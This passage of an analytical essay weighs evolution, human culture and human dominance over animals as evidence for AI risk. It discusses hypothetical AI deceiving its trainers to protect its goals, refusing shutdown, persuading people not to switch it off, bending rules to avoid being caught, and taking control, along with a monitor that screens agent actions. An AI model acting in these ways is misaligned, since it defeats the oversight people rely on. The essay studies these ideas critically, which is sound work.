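Yudkowsky and Soares also accept the difference, but think it makes AI more dangerous. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement, they argue that evolution had to find simple solutions because the human genome is small, at about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Our ancestors benefited from seeming friendly, and making them real friends was simpler than encoding complete instructions for faking it. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, calculates how a small change to each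 of billions or trillions of parameters would affect the result. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this leaves room for a vast number of separate patterns of behaviour, so training can produce friendly conversation without any friendliness behind it.

This claim about gradient descent may be right, but the gap between human desires and fitness does not support it. In this argument, human friendship is an example of natural selection doing better than AI training would. The argument also undermines the original analogy because, if it is right, the two processes differ in the respect that determines what goals they produce.

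In the earlier numerical example, the genome objection raises P(E | not X), the chance that human desires would have diverged from fitness without any general mechanism. If no genome could have specified a desire for fitness, that chance was close to 1, and the divergence is almost no evidence about AI.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that a simpler goal was available. Ancestral humans knew nothing about genes, but they did know their grandchildren, and evolution still did not give them an overriding desire to have as many grandchildren as possible. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines that if people cared only about fitness, women past menopause would look after their grandchildren and then kill themselves once they became too ill to be worth feeding. This reply weakens the genome objection but does not remove it. "Grandchild" is much easier to understand than "gene", but each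 child still has to learn what it means, and a genome would need some way to attach an overriding desire to an idea the child has not yet learned.

Modern adults understand fitness, but this has barely changed what they want. One of Sotala's critics points out that a man could increase his fitness by more than 10,000% by donating sperm as often as possible, as a few men with hundreds of children have done. Almost everyone who hears this does nothing about it. So a mind can understand the criterion that shaped it without adopting it.

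People have understood natural selection for less than two centuries, so evolution has had only a few generations to act on minds that understand it. By contrast, modern AI systems are exposed to human values directly in their training data, as Pope notes in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Developers can keep adjusting a system after it has learned what people want. Human evolution therefore does not show what happens when training continues after the system has understood the goal.

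Hubinger and colleagues explain that even a system that understood what its training rewarded might behave well only to stop the training from changing its goals. Natural selection does not edit a person's genes in response to what that person does, so human evolution offers no clear example of this. The case for it has to come from theory or from experiments on AI models.

### Did evolution train one system or many?

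People who use the analogy often talk as if evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and then deployed them in the modern one. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. Each brain learns throughout its life from rewards and prediction errors, so ancestral and modern humans are like separate training runs of the same learning system on different data. We would expect two AI systems trained on different data to behave differently, but the worry about AI is that a single trained system will behave differently in a new setting.

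A defender could answer that the genome has changed little between the two environments. The genome builds the parts of the brain that make sugar taste good and sex feel pleasurable, and these parts now operate in surroundings they did not evolve in. This answer works if the trained AI corresponds to the brain's reward system. But in that case, people's adult desires come from a further stage of learning that ordinary AI training lacks.

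Pope's objection does not remove every example, because some people did meet the new environment as adults. The contraceptive pill reached the American market in 1960, and many of the women who first used it had grown up without it, so their minds were already trained when they encountered the new technology. They didn't need new desires to have fewer children. But the pill probably helped many of them to have the families they already wanted. Their behaviour departed from what evolution had favoured, but not clearly from the values they had learned during their lives.

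Pope also points out that developers can correct mistakes that evolution could not. Ice cream did not exist in the ancestral environment, so selection could not act against a craving for it. Developers can look for bad behaviour in an AI and penalize it. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* similarly argues that training an AI for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. A breeder has an aim, watches each generation and can change which animals to breed from.

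Developers can correct a mistake only if they can see it. In Hubinger and colleagues' training mazes, where every door is red, a trainer who watched only behaviour could not tell an agent that seeks doors from one that seeks red things. The trainer could test them with a blue door, but only after thinking to do so. This example shows, without relying on facts about human evolution, how developers could miss an unintended goal.

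### Do eight billion people count as a failure?

Jacob Cannell, another critic of the analogy, has argued that humans are an evolutionary success. There are more than eight billion of us, and other great apes are rare by comparison. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that our varied desires led to industrial civilization, which made the population explode. People who cared only about babies might never have built it, so there might be fewer humans today.

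This is hard to test, and population size is the wrong measure. Natural selection favours variants that out-reproduce others in the same population, even if their spread makes the whole population less fertile. Sotala gives the example of a bush that evolves a trunk and spreads because it takes light and water from its neighbours. Once every plant is tall, they all put energy into trunks that could have gone into fruit, and they leave fewer offspring. So the size of a population does not show whether its members want what would increase their own fitness. In the Swedish study, most people could have had many more descendants than they did.

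The same post also disputes how Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "gene". Biologists use it both for a stretch of DNA and for a unit of heredity, and natural selection favours traits that offspring inherit, whatever material carries them. An animal could easily make extra copies of its DNA in every cell without becoming any fitter. If the children in the thought experiment could still pass on their parents' traits without DNA, their parents would not have failed in evolutionary terms. This is a good objection to the thought experiment, but not to the evidence from sperm banks and birth rates.

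One commenter on the post says that humans reproduce much more than chance would predict but much less than they could, and that whether to call this "aligned" is a matter of interpretation. The commenter would probably still call an AI inner misaligned if it had the same relationship to its training. What such a system would do next matters more for AI risk. Yudkowsky and Soares expect human desires to drift further from fitness as technology improves. The critics reply that birth rates need not keep falling. If they stay low for long enough, selection should favour people who strongly want children. An AI that had already taken power would face no similar correction unless people could still retrain it.

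### Learning within one lifetime

Pope thinks the best human comparison for AI training is what happens inside one person's brain. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes distinguishes an outer algorithm from the inner algorithm it edits. When developers train an AI to play Pac-Man, for example, the outer algorithm is the learning process, which repeatedly edits the inner algorithm that plays the game. In the evolutionary analogy, natural selection is the outer algorithm and the brain is the inner one. In Pope's lifetime analogy, the outer algorithm is the brain's reward and learning system, which produces the values a person acquires while growing up.

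The lifetime analogy suggests a more hopeful answer. The brain rewards sweet food, warmth, company and approval, and people grow up to value good meals, comfort, friendship and respect. Friendship and love deviate from genetic fitness, but they are close to what we would expect from what the brain rewards. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also prefers this analogy, because brains and language models are both networks that change through many small, local adjustments, and both learn by prediction and reinforcement, using a great deal of language.

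The analogy with AI training is imperfect. Evolution had a very long time to develop a reward system that works well with the human brain, while developers are still inventing their scoring rules. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human love and friendship depended on particular features of our evolutionary history, so an AI might not acquire them even from similar rewards. People also do not simply come to value whatever is most rewarding. For example, someone may refuse to try heroin because they expect to enjoy it too much. Developers might welcome this independence in an AI with good values, but it makes an AI's values harder to predict from the rewards alone.

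People also disagree about which human process AI training resembles. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that gradient descent corresponds to evolution and that human learning corresponds to in-context learning. In in-context learning, a trained model learns from the text it is given without any change to its parameters. He thinks AI training looks so unlike human learning because people have been comparing the wrong processes.

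Both sides can be partly right. Training starts from a largely random network and requires enormous amounts of data, so Buckman's comparison may better explain why AI systems learn so slowly. But the genome objection was about whether the process adjusts the mind directly. Gradient descent and learning in the brain both do, while natural selection does not, so the lifetime comparison is probably the better guide to how goals form. Choosing between the two comparisons requires looking at how AI training works, and the more people know about that, the less they need either one.

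### Which claim survives?

Unintended goals are clearly possible. A process can select minds by one criterion and produce minds that pursue something else, as evolution did with humans. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* and Sotala both concede this much.

The human case does not show that AI systems are likely to acquire unintended goals. It is a single case, the genome objection attributes much of it to something AI training lacks, and learning within a lifetime suggests a smaller gap. The human case also doesn't show how bad unintended goals would be. Soares distinguishes two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that people regularly trade fitness off against other values. The second is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only as much as people value fitness. The Swedish data support the first claim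 but don't bear on the second.

No one has refuted the most ambitious claim either, which is that AI systems will probably acquire unintended goals because proxies take little computation and training often does not distinguish them from the real goal. But its support comes almost entirely from Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning about learning systems, which would be just as strong if humans had never evolved. The human case adds a little, because evolution could perhaps have made people care more about grandchildren but did not. In the invented example, someone who thought the genome explained most but not all of the gap might choose a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which would raise the probability of dangerous unintended goals only slightly.

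## Does the rapid rise of human culture show that AI abilities will outrun alignment?

Unintended goals in a weak AI system may do little damage, and developers may have time to correct them. Soares fears that this time will run out suddenly. He expects that some team will eventually build an AI that performs well in situations far from those it was trained on, and masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. It may not need training in its most impressive skills, just as humans can do engineering without having evolved for it.

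He imagines a company called OpenMind whose AI follows instructions in video games, answers moral questions well and lets certain characters remove it from a game. The staff conclude that alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, is easy. Then the AI takes the sharp left turn, and its abilities become far more general. The habits of accurate thinking it learned in training still work, because they are useful everywhere, but it is no longer willing to leave a game, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

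Soares does not assume that the AI rewrites its own code. He points out that people left other animals far behind without being able to redesign their own brains. The jump he has in mind comes from whatever general intelligence humans have and chimpanzees lack. The human precedent therefore has to support both the claim that abilities can jump and the claim that alignment fails when they do. The gap between human desires and fitness only weakly supports the claim about alignment, so the argument depends heavily on why human abilities rose so fast.

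### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Pope answers Soares in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. In an ordinary animal species, he argues, members learn throughout their lives, but everything they have learned disappears when they die. Only their genes carry information to the next generation, and natural selection changes those slightly each time. Humans escaped this limit through culture, by teaching some of what they know to their children, who can then add to it.

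Pope estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. He supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates. Natural selection makes one update in the same period. If only 1 part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, culture still gains the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation.

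Nobody has measured these quantities, and the calculation treats one update in a brain as equal to one round of selection across a species. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably worth more. The conclusion doesn't depend on exact figures, though. If only 1 part in 10 million persisted, culture would still be about 120 times faster.

Pope thinks that individual ability rose smoothly as human brains grew, with no sudden jump, but that each generation passed on almost none of what it learned. On this account, progress sped up enormously once people began to pass on a little more through culture.

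He argues that AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training billions of small systems, deleting each one and slightly adjusting the design. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. For example, if every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest. Reusing all that earlier work would help, but not by a factor of thousands.

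Pope says a developer could repeat the human jump only by building a learning process whose own objective left out human values, giving it about a billion times more learning than the process that designed it, and then letting it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run it have fitted landmines in place of hubcaps. Other car makers still have to worry about fuel tank fires, but they learn almost nothing about that danger from EVO-Inc., because there is no general "explodeyness" that spreads from one car maker to another.

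Pope concludes that if we understand what caused humans' rapid rise, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should not use evolution to forecast the speed of AI progress, even as an illustration.

### How much should the human jump change our minds?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since two cases almost never have exactly the same causes. He also imagines a history in which civilization developed through slow, steady gains over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. He argues that anyone who saw that history would worry less about a sharp left turn in AI, so the history we did see must count as evidence for one.

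Pope replies that the human jump in abilities was nearly certain whether or not there is a general tendency for abilities to jump in any process that produces intelligence, because what people learned was lost when they died until culture let them pass it on. If Pope is right, the human jump is almost no evidence for or against such a tendency.

The rules of probability partly support Mowshowitz. A person's prior probability for T must equal the average of their probabilities for T after seeing J and after seeing no J, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if slow progress would have lowered the probability of T, a jump must raise it, though possibly by very little. The table uses invented numbers for someone who gives T a prior probability of 0.5 and sets P(J | T) at 0.999.

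| P(J \| not T) | Probability of T after a jump | Probability of T after slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.001 |

In every row, slow progress would have been very good news about AI, but in the top row the jump raises the probability of T by only about a fifth of a percentage point. Similarly, we would think much worse of a bridge's engineers if it collapsed overnight, but we don't think much better of them each morning it is still standing. Mowshowitz's imagined history therefore shows that the jump is evidence for T, but not how strong that evidence is.

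Pope also says he finds the imagined history almost impossible. It would contradict nearly everything he believes about how learning systems gain abilities, so he can't say in advance what he would then expect of AI. That is reasonable, but "no evidence" is still too strong. The jump would be no evidence only if it were equally likely with and without a general tendency, and Pope says only that both probabilities are close to 1.

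Mowshowitz later made a concession too, agreeing that if the human jump was bound to happen for known reasons, people should discuss those reasons instead of citing the jump. He added that most people would not find the reasons obvious without first seeing the result. So the dispute is about P(J | not T), which depends on whether Pope has explained the jump correctly.

### Transferring only what the two processes share

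Pope recommends building causal models of evolution and AI development rather than judging the precedent by how much the two resemble each other. We would use what happened in human evolution to revise our beliefs about the causes in the evolutionary model. We would then apply those revisions to AI, only for causes that appear in both models, and see whether our forecast changes.

One shared cause is that a learning process makes more progress when it is more powerful and runs for longer. In the model of AI development, this predicts that AI systems will keep improving as developers use more computing power. In the model of evolution, it predicts explosive progress, because culture suddenly made use of a vast amount of learning that had previously been lost. Someone can therefore be certain of the shared cause and still expect no comparable jump in AI.

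The method still allows some evidence from biology. Pope notes that people learn from far less text than the language model GPT-4 needed. A learning system that uses data more efficiently must therefore be possible, which is a useful lesson for AI developers. As with the physicists' model of black holes, the evidence must bear on something that both systems share.

Mowshowitz objects that Pope makes the conditions for a repeat too strict. He argues that an AI containing a powerful learner with its own goals could be dangerous whether or not anyone meant to create it, that an advantage much smaller than a billionfold might be enough, and that supervisors might be present but ineffective. Pope answers that he was listing only what would reproduce the human mechanism, and never claimed to rule out other dangers. This defends his list, but it leaves open the possibility that an AI could make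 a sudden leap for reasons unrelated to culture.

The method also depends on correct causal models. If some unrecognized cause contributed to the human jump and also affects AI development, people using a model that omits it will wrongly ignore the precedent.

### How well does anyone understand the origin of culture?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, calls Pope's account of evolutionary history something between "speculative" and "wrong". Animals pass on what they have gained in many ways besides genes. Parents teach, the young imitate them, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit emphasizes mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain. If animals already had such a rich channel for copying one another, and using it more would have brought enormous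 benefits, he finds it suspicious that they did not evolve to use it more.

Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have started a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread, changed and competed. This process led to the use of fire, language and new ways of cooperating. He illustrates the difference with a fantasy world in which any ancestor who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell and becomes 50% fitter. These ancestors can already copy far more than 128 bits and lack only the right string, so the change is sudden once someone stumbles on it. If human history was like this, a sudden jump in AI abilities would be easier to imagine than on Pope's account.

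Modern humans are unusually good at learning from one another, but Kulveit warns against inferring that this ability caused the rapid rise of culture. Humans have been adapting to life with culture for thousands of generations, so the ability may be a result of culture rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are harmless compared with wolves, but they did not appear because wolves had an unused reserve of harmlessness.

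A commenter replies that the animal channels are far weaker than language. Imitation copies an action without the reason for it, and animals don't learn how to build a better dam from an existing one. Pope's argument would still hold if he had claimed only that animals fail to improve on what earlier generations learned. This is a good reply because his argument requires learning to accumulate, and a little copying does not guarantee that. But it doesn't explain why accumulation began in one lineage, or why it began when it did.

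Kulveit's objection weakens Pope's premise but doesn't restore Soares's argument, because Kulveit also doubts that anyone can draw strong conclusions about sudden jumps from human evolution. Someone who shares these doubts can't be almost certain that the jump would have happened without a general tendency, so they can no longer use the top row of the table. They might choose the middle row, where the jump raises the probability of T from 0.50 to 0.57.

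Anson Ho reached a similarly cautious view in an earlier review of what evolution implies about "takeoff", the period in which AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. He describes Yudkowsky's argument that intelligence can improve abruptly, since humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with vastly different success. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting strongly for the relevant abilities until recently. He expects AI progress to be smoother because developers always select for usefulness. Ho also covers an argument that is close to Pope's but reaches the opposite conclusion. It holds that individual learning builds up until social learning releases it, and that something similar could happen with AI. Ho asks when the selection pressures are supposed to have changed, and what the evidence for that is. He thinks nobody can settle the debate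 without answers to such questions.

Ho also shows that whether progress looks sudden depends on what we measure. LEDs appeared around 1960 and improved drastically in the 1990s. A graph of LED efficiency has a sharp bend, but a graph of the best available lighting rises more smoothly. Soares measures what humans can do with machines and finds a sharp bend, while Pope considers the learning ability of individual brains and expects a smooth curve. Both could be right about the same history, and it isn't obvious which measure to compare with AI. Ho concludes that evolution is a reasonable analogy, but that people would need much more evidence or understanding to use it rigorously as evidence.

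### AI systems that help to build AI

Pope accepts that AI progress could still become very fast if AI systems do AI research or gather new training data for themselves. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, and easier to study in advance, because developers can already experiment with both. Mowshowitz thinks Pope has reintroduced the analogy with human culture, since AI systems that improve other AI systems are like people working out how to teach other people, and systems that collect data are like people writing textbooks.

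Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but argues in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that Pope leaves out much of what makes culture powerful. People not only pass on ideas but also select the good ones and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data. Language models learn from an enormous stock of ideas people have passed on, but when Byrnes wrote his review, the public models could not permanently correct their own knowledge as the mathematicians can. He expects a transition when AI systems can do so in any field.

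AI companies have since reported some movement in this direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

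A different experiment comes closer to what Byrnes describes. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to close the gap between a weak result and the best achievable one on an AI safety problem. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

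Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

These figures should be treated with caution, partly because they come from a company describing its own product. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Anthropic also says that its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that people have become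 the bottleneck because they can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. If AI did 80% of a project instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, the project would go only five times faster.

These developments restore part of the parallel, because AI systems now help to produce the knowledge and tools that go into their successors. But in Pope's account, the human jump was so large because culture replaced a process that lost almost everything individuals learned, and the new developments don't restore that part. AI systems are joining human researchers who already keep and build on what they learn. AI research might still accelerate sharply. The evidence for this comes from measurements of AI systems and from the returns to research that Chan and colleagues analyse, and it would be equally strong if humans had developed slowly.

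### Would alignment fail at the same time?

In Soares's account, a rapid rise in ability is dangerous only if alignment does not keep up. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, and expects none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. He thinks developers might have to adjust a technique for a new type of model, but would not have to start again. He recommends that researchers test this prediction by combining techniques from the two lists. Mowshowitz replies that people who fear a sharp left turn already expect current techniques to work on current systems. They expect these techniques to fail once systems become much more capable, and tests on weaker systems provide only limited reassurance about that.

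Byrnes offers a story to replace the evolutionary analogy. A demigod called Ev designs the human brain 100,000 years ago and wants people to spread their genes. She gives them drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain, checks that they behave well in Africa, and leaves. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. People's inventions have given them options she never tested, and they behave in ways she did not foresee.

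Ev deliberately designs a learning system and its rewards, so the story avoids the objection that natural selection is nothing like a developer. But Ev is fictional, and Byrnes admits that we can imagine her as either pleased or horrified by what she finds, so the story can't show that alignment fails as abilities grow. It does explain how AI systems that invent new technologies could put themselves in situations that nobody had tested them in.

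Developers can also supervise their AIs as they run, whereas Ev left people alone for 100,000 years. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by the research agents on its main internal platform before the action takes effect, and Mint reports that in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system selects about 50 cases a week for people to examine. Pope's condition that the learner runs without supervision doesn't hold for developers who work this way, although the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones the monitor missed.

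## Does human dominance over other animals show that more intelligent AI would dominate humans?

The comparison with gorillas applies whether AI overtakes people suddenly or gradually, because it concerns what would happen afterwards. In a 1951 lecture, the computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said that people should therefore expect them to take control. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls this expectation a natural response to the puzzle of how people could keep power forever over machines far more powerful than themselves. The puzzle's premises are that human intelligence gives people power over other species and that people will build machines with superhuman intelligence.

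### The argument in premises

Russell's gorilla problem is a question. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, turns the same comparison into the second species argument. Put together, the two versions have five premises:

1. Humans control what happens to other animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
3. These systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
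4. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
5. Their greater intelligence will let them take control from humans, as human intelligence gave humans control over other animals.

If all five are true, humanity will lose control of its future. Ngo claims only a significant chance of this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. Ngo is most confident that people will build such systems, and least confident that they will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.

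The comparison with gorillas is relevant only to the first and last premises. Ngo's reasons for the others don't depend on facts about other animals. He expects AI systems to be agents because many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour. He expects their goals to conflict with ours because human desires are complicated and developers have poor tools for shaping an AI's goals.

Carlsmith uses the comparison to support a background view that intelligent agents have enormous power to transform the world, so creating agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". He would give the same warning about creating a new biological species. In a later essay, he shortens the second species argument to one premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second and more powerful advanced species, and the conclusion "That's scary." He uses this version to prompt intuitions when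 he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. He has several doubts about it, starting with whether intelligence explains human control.

### Does intelligence or culture explain human control?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Because people are not especially strong or fast, Boudry and Friederich attribute this to intelligence, above all the collective intelligence of organized groups.

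Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so a gap in intelligence is not enough to give one species control over another. A defender of the analogy could answer that control requires intelligence above some threshold, which humans passed and chimpanzees did not. But we would still need to know what passing the threshold lets humans do that chimpanzees can't. The obvious candidate is building on what other people have learned. Carlsmith also notes that a single human without help or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

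The timing of human dominance also suggests that individual intelligence was not enough to produce it. Klotz (2026) estimates in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that our species is roughly 300,000 years old and that 70,000 years ago it numbered perhaps a few hundred thousand people. If individual intelligence were enough, humans should have become dominant much earlier, unless their brains improved greatly after the species first appeared. Accumulated knowledge and larger networks of cooperation explain the delay more easily.

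AI systems could have a culture too, so this doesn't mean that AI is safe. Russell expects general-purpose AI to have access to all human knowledge and skills. Ngo thinks that AIs will copy themselves, learn from one another and improve one another, and that this will matter a great deal once they reach human level. But people, unlike gorillas, can write down what they know and raise armies, so an AI more intelligent than any single person would still face states, companies and scientific communities. The precedent therefore supports the premise about AI taking control only if AI systems together had a large lead over human organizations, not just over individuals.

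Human control also has limits. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry observes that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. The intelligence gap between people and germs is far greater than that between people and gorillas, but germs are much harder to control. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to who will control whom. But in relation to AI, people are probably more like gorillas than germs, since people are large, easy to find and slow to reproduce.

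Klotz questions whether intelligence has been a success. Horseshoe crabs have survived without anything like general intelligence for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as our species has existed. He argues that people overrate intelligence because they judge success by things intelligence is useful for, such as technology. He may be right, but the second species argument is about control, and Klotz accepts that humans dominate their environment. A species can also destroy others without lasting long itself.

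### Does dominance need a drive to dominate?

An agent that could take control might not want to. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make this objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal compete but don't make it want to dominate. Humans associate intelligence with dominance because they descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain status and reproduce. Female Asian elephants are also among the most intelligent animals, but they live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Zador and LeCun think AI can apply its intelligence to whatever goals people set, because it never needed to evolve a survival instinct.

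The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018) that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody worries that they will carry off cattle. In his view, natural selection gave humans both the ability to reason and a desire to beat rivals and collect resources, but engineers could build AI that uses its intelligence to serve people. He compares such AI to the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

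This objection seriously weakens the precedent. Humans have both great intelligence and evolved desires, so their history cannot show how an intelligent being without those desires would behave. Boudry and Friederich argue that intelligent aliens that evolved by natural selection might well be selfish and hungry for power, as humans often are, but that people can't assume the same about a machine they designed.

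But humans have helped wipe out other species without wanting to dominate them, and an AI could similarly harm people while pursuing something else. It would still need goals that it pursued persistently and on a large scale. Ngo himself says that humans succeeded through a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as through intelligence.

Defenders of the second species argument reply that an AI would not need an evolved drive, because power is useful for most goals. Russell expects the dangerous goals to be ones that people put into the machine and specified badly. Carlsmith contrasts such an AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to prevent the cleanup. An AI that planned ahead might well try to stop people from correcting it.

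This may be a good reply, but it is the theoretical argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on what happened to gorillas. A reader who agrees with Thorstad that the theoretical arguments fail cannot use it to defend the precedent. Boudry, who takes evolutionary risks from AI seriously, also thinks instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

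Animal behaviour gives the reply a little independent support. Zador and LeCun mention that male elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. So even among elephants, dominance tends to appear where it is useful. But male elephants evolved the urge to fight over many generations, and no elephant had to work out that fighting leads to offspring. An AI without such an urge would have to realize that power was useful and then act on it, and elephant behaviour can't show whether it would.

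Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* accepts that AI may have no wish to dominate, but points out that humans do. It expects the immediate threat to come from hybrids, such as a company with a human owner and machines running its operations and research. This is a reason to worry about AI, but the danger is that some people would use machines to dominate others, which is different from a second species dominating humans.

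### Gorillas did not build humans

The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line about 10 million years ago "by pure chance", as a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) puts it, whereas people are building AI deliberately. Carlsmith considers this difference a more important weakness in the analogy than the example of the mice. People can control much of the process that produces an AI, while chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He adds that nobody knows whether this control will be enough.

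Before people give an AI any power, they can examine it, change its goals or decide not to build it. Gorillas could do none of this with early humans. People also provide everything an AI runs on, whereas humans never depended on gorillas for what they needed. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that designs a better microprocessor for itself. It would then need a factory to make the chip, materials from all over the world and a great deal of energy.

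However, companies have many reasons to hand power to AI, while gorillas had no reason to make humans more powerful. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects firms to give AI agents access to bank accounts and the authority to hire and fire people, because firms that refuse will lose to those that don't. He also expects some AIs to embed themselves in power grids, financial systems and people's personal lives. People would then depend on AI as much as it depended on them, and would find it hard to switch AI off.

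Human dominance is good evidence that a species with a large lead in knowledge and cooperation can end up controlling another species, even without meaning to. This evidence is strong enough to change the mind of someone who doubted it. But human dominance is very weak evidence about what an AI would want. Natural selection would probably have given humans competitive desires whether or not intelligence generally produces them, so their having these desires is almost no evidence that it does. Human dominance is also weak evidence about what happens when the less intelligent side designs the more intelligent one, because other animals didn't design humans.

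### Could natural selection act on AI itself?

Zador and LeCun assume that AI systems will not go through natural selection. Hendrycks argues that they literally will. If he is right, the same process produces both AI systems and animals, so connecting them does not require an analogy.

Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ, these differences must cause some to survive and reproduce more than others, and the differences must be passed on. Many different AI systems already exist, some are more successful than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into new systems. Hendrycks also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, except in special circumstances such as cooperation within an ant colony. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be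 selfish, meaning they will pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

Hendrycks describes how this might happen. Companies give their AI agents goals such as planning a marketing campaign, along with rules such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company might write "don't get caught breaking the law" instead. Its agent has more options, so it generally performs better, and other companies copy the looser rule. After months without a mistake, managers stop checking what their agents do. Agents that persuade people to give them more freedom, or never to switch them off, last longer than agents that don't. All of this can happen without anyone intending it. A human generation takes decades, but he thinks many generations of AI could pass within minutes.

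He believes we can predict this without knowing how future AI systems will work, just as people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity. But those people could check their predictions against a long record of earlier eclipses, and no such record exists for populations of advanced AI agents. His prediction therefore depends on whether Lewontin's conditions are enough to produce selfishness.

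### Is AI more like a wild animal or a dog?

Boudry and Friederich argue that Lewontin's conditions are not enough to produce selfishness, because dog breeding also meets them. Dogs vary, they pass on their traits, and some leave more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the selecting or what they select for. Hendrycks disregards the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little importance in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich reply that this difference determines whether the result is selfish, and dog breeding shows that they are right.

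Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In typical biological evolution, offspring inherit traits from one or two parents, and lineages change in small steps. AI companies, by contrast, borrow ideas from their rivals and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Most importantly, people look ahead when they decide which systems to build, release or abandon. In the respect that matters most for selfishness, Boudry and Friederich think AI development is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild.

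Domesticated animals are not always safe. Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. So the dispute is about what companies and their customers will select for. Hendrycks expects competition to favour whichever agents are most effective. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying and nuclear power became safer over the decades despite economic competition. Passengers care about safety, so airlines compete on it, and regulators enforce it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline.

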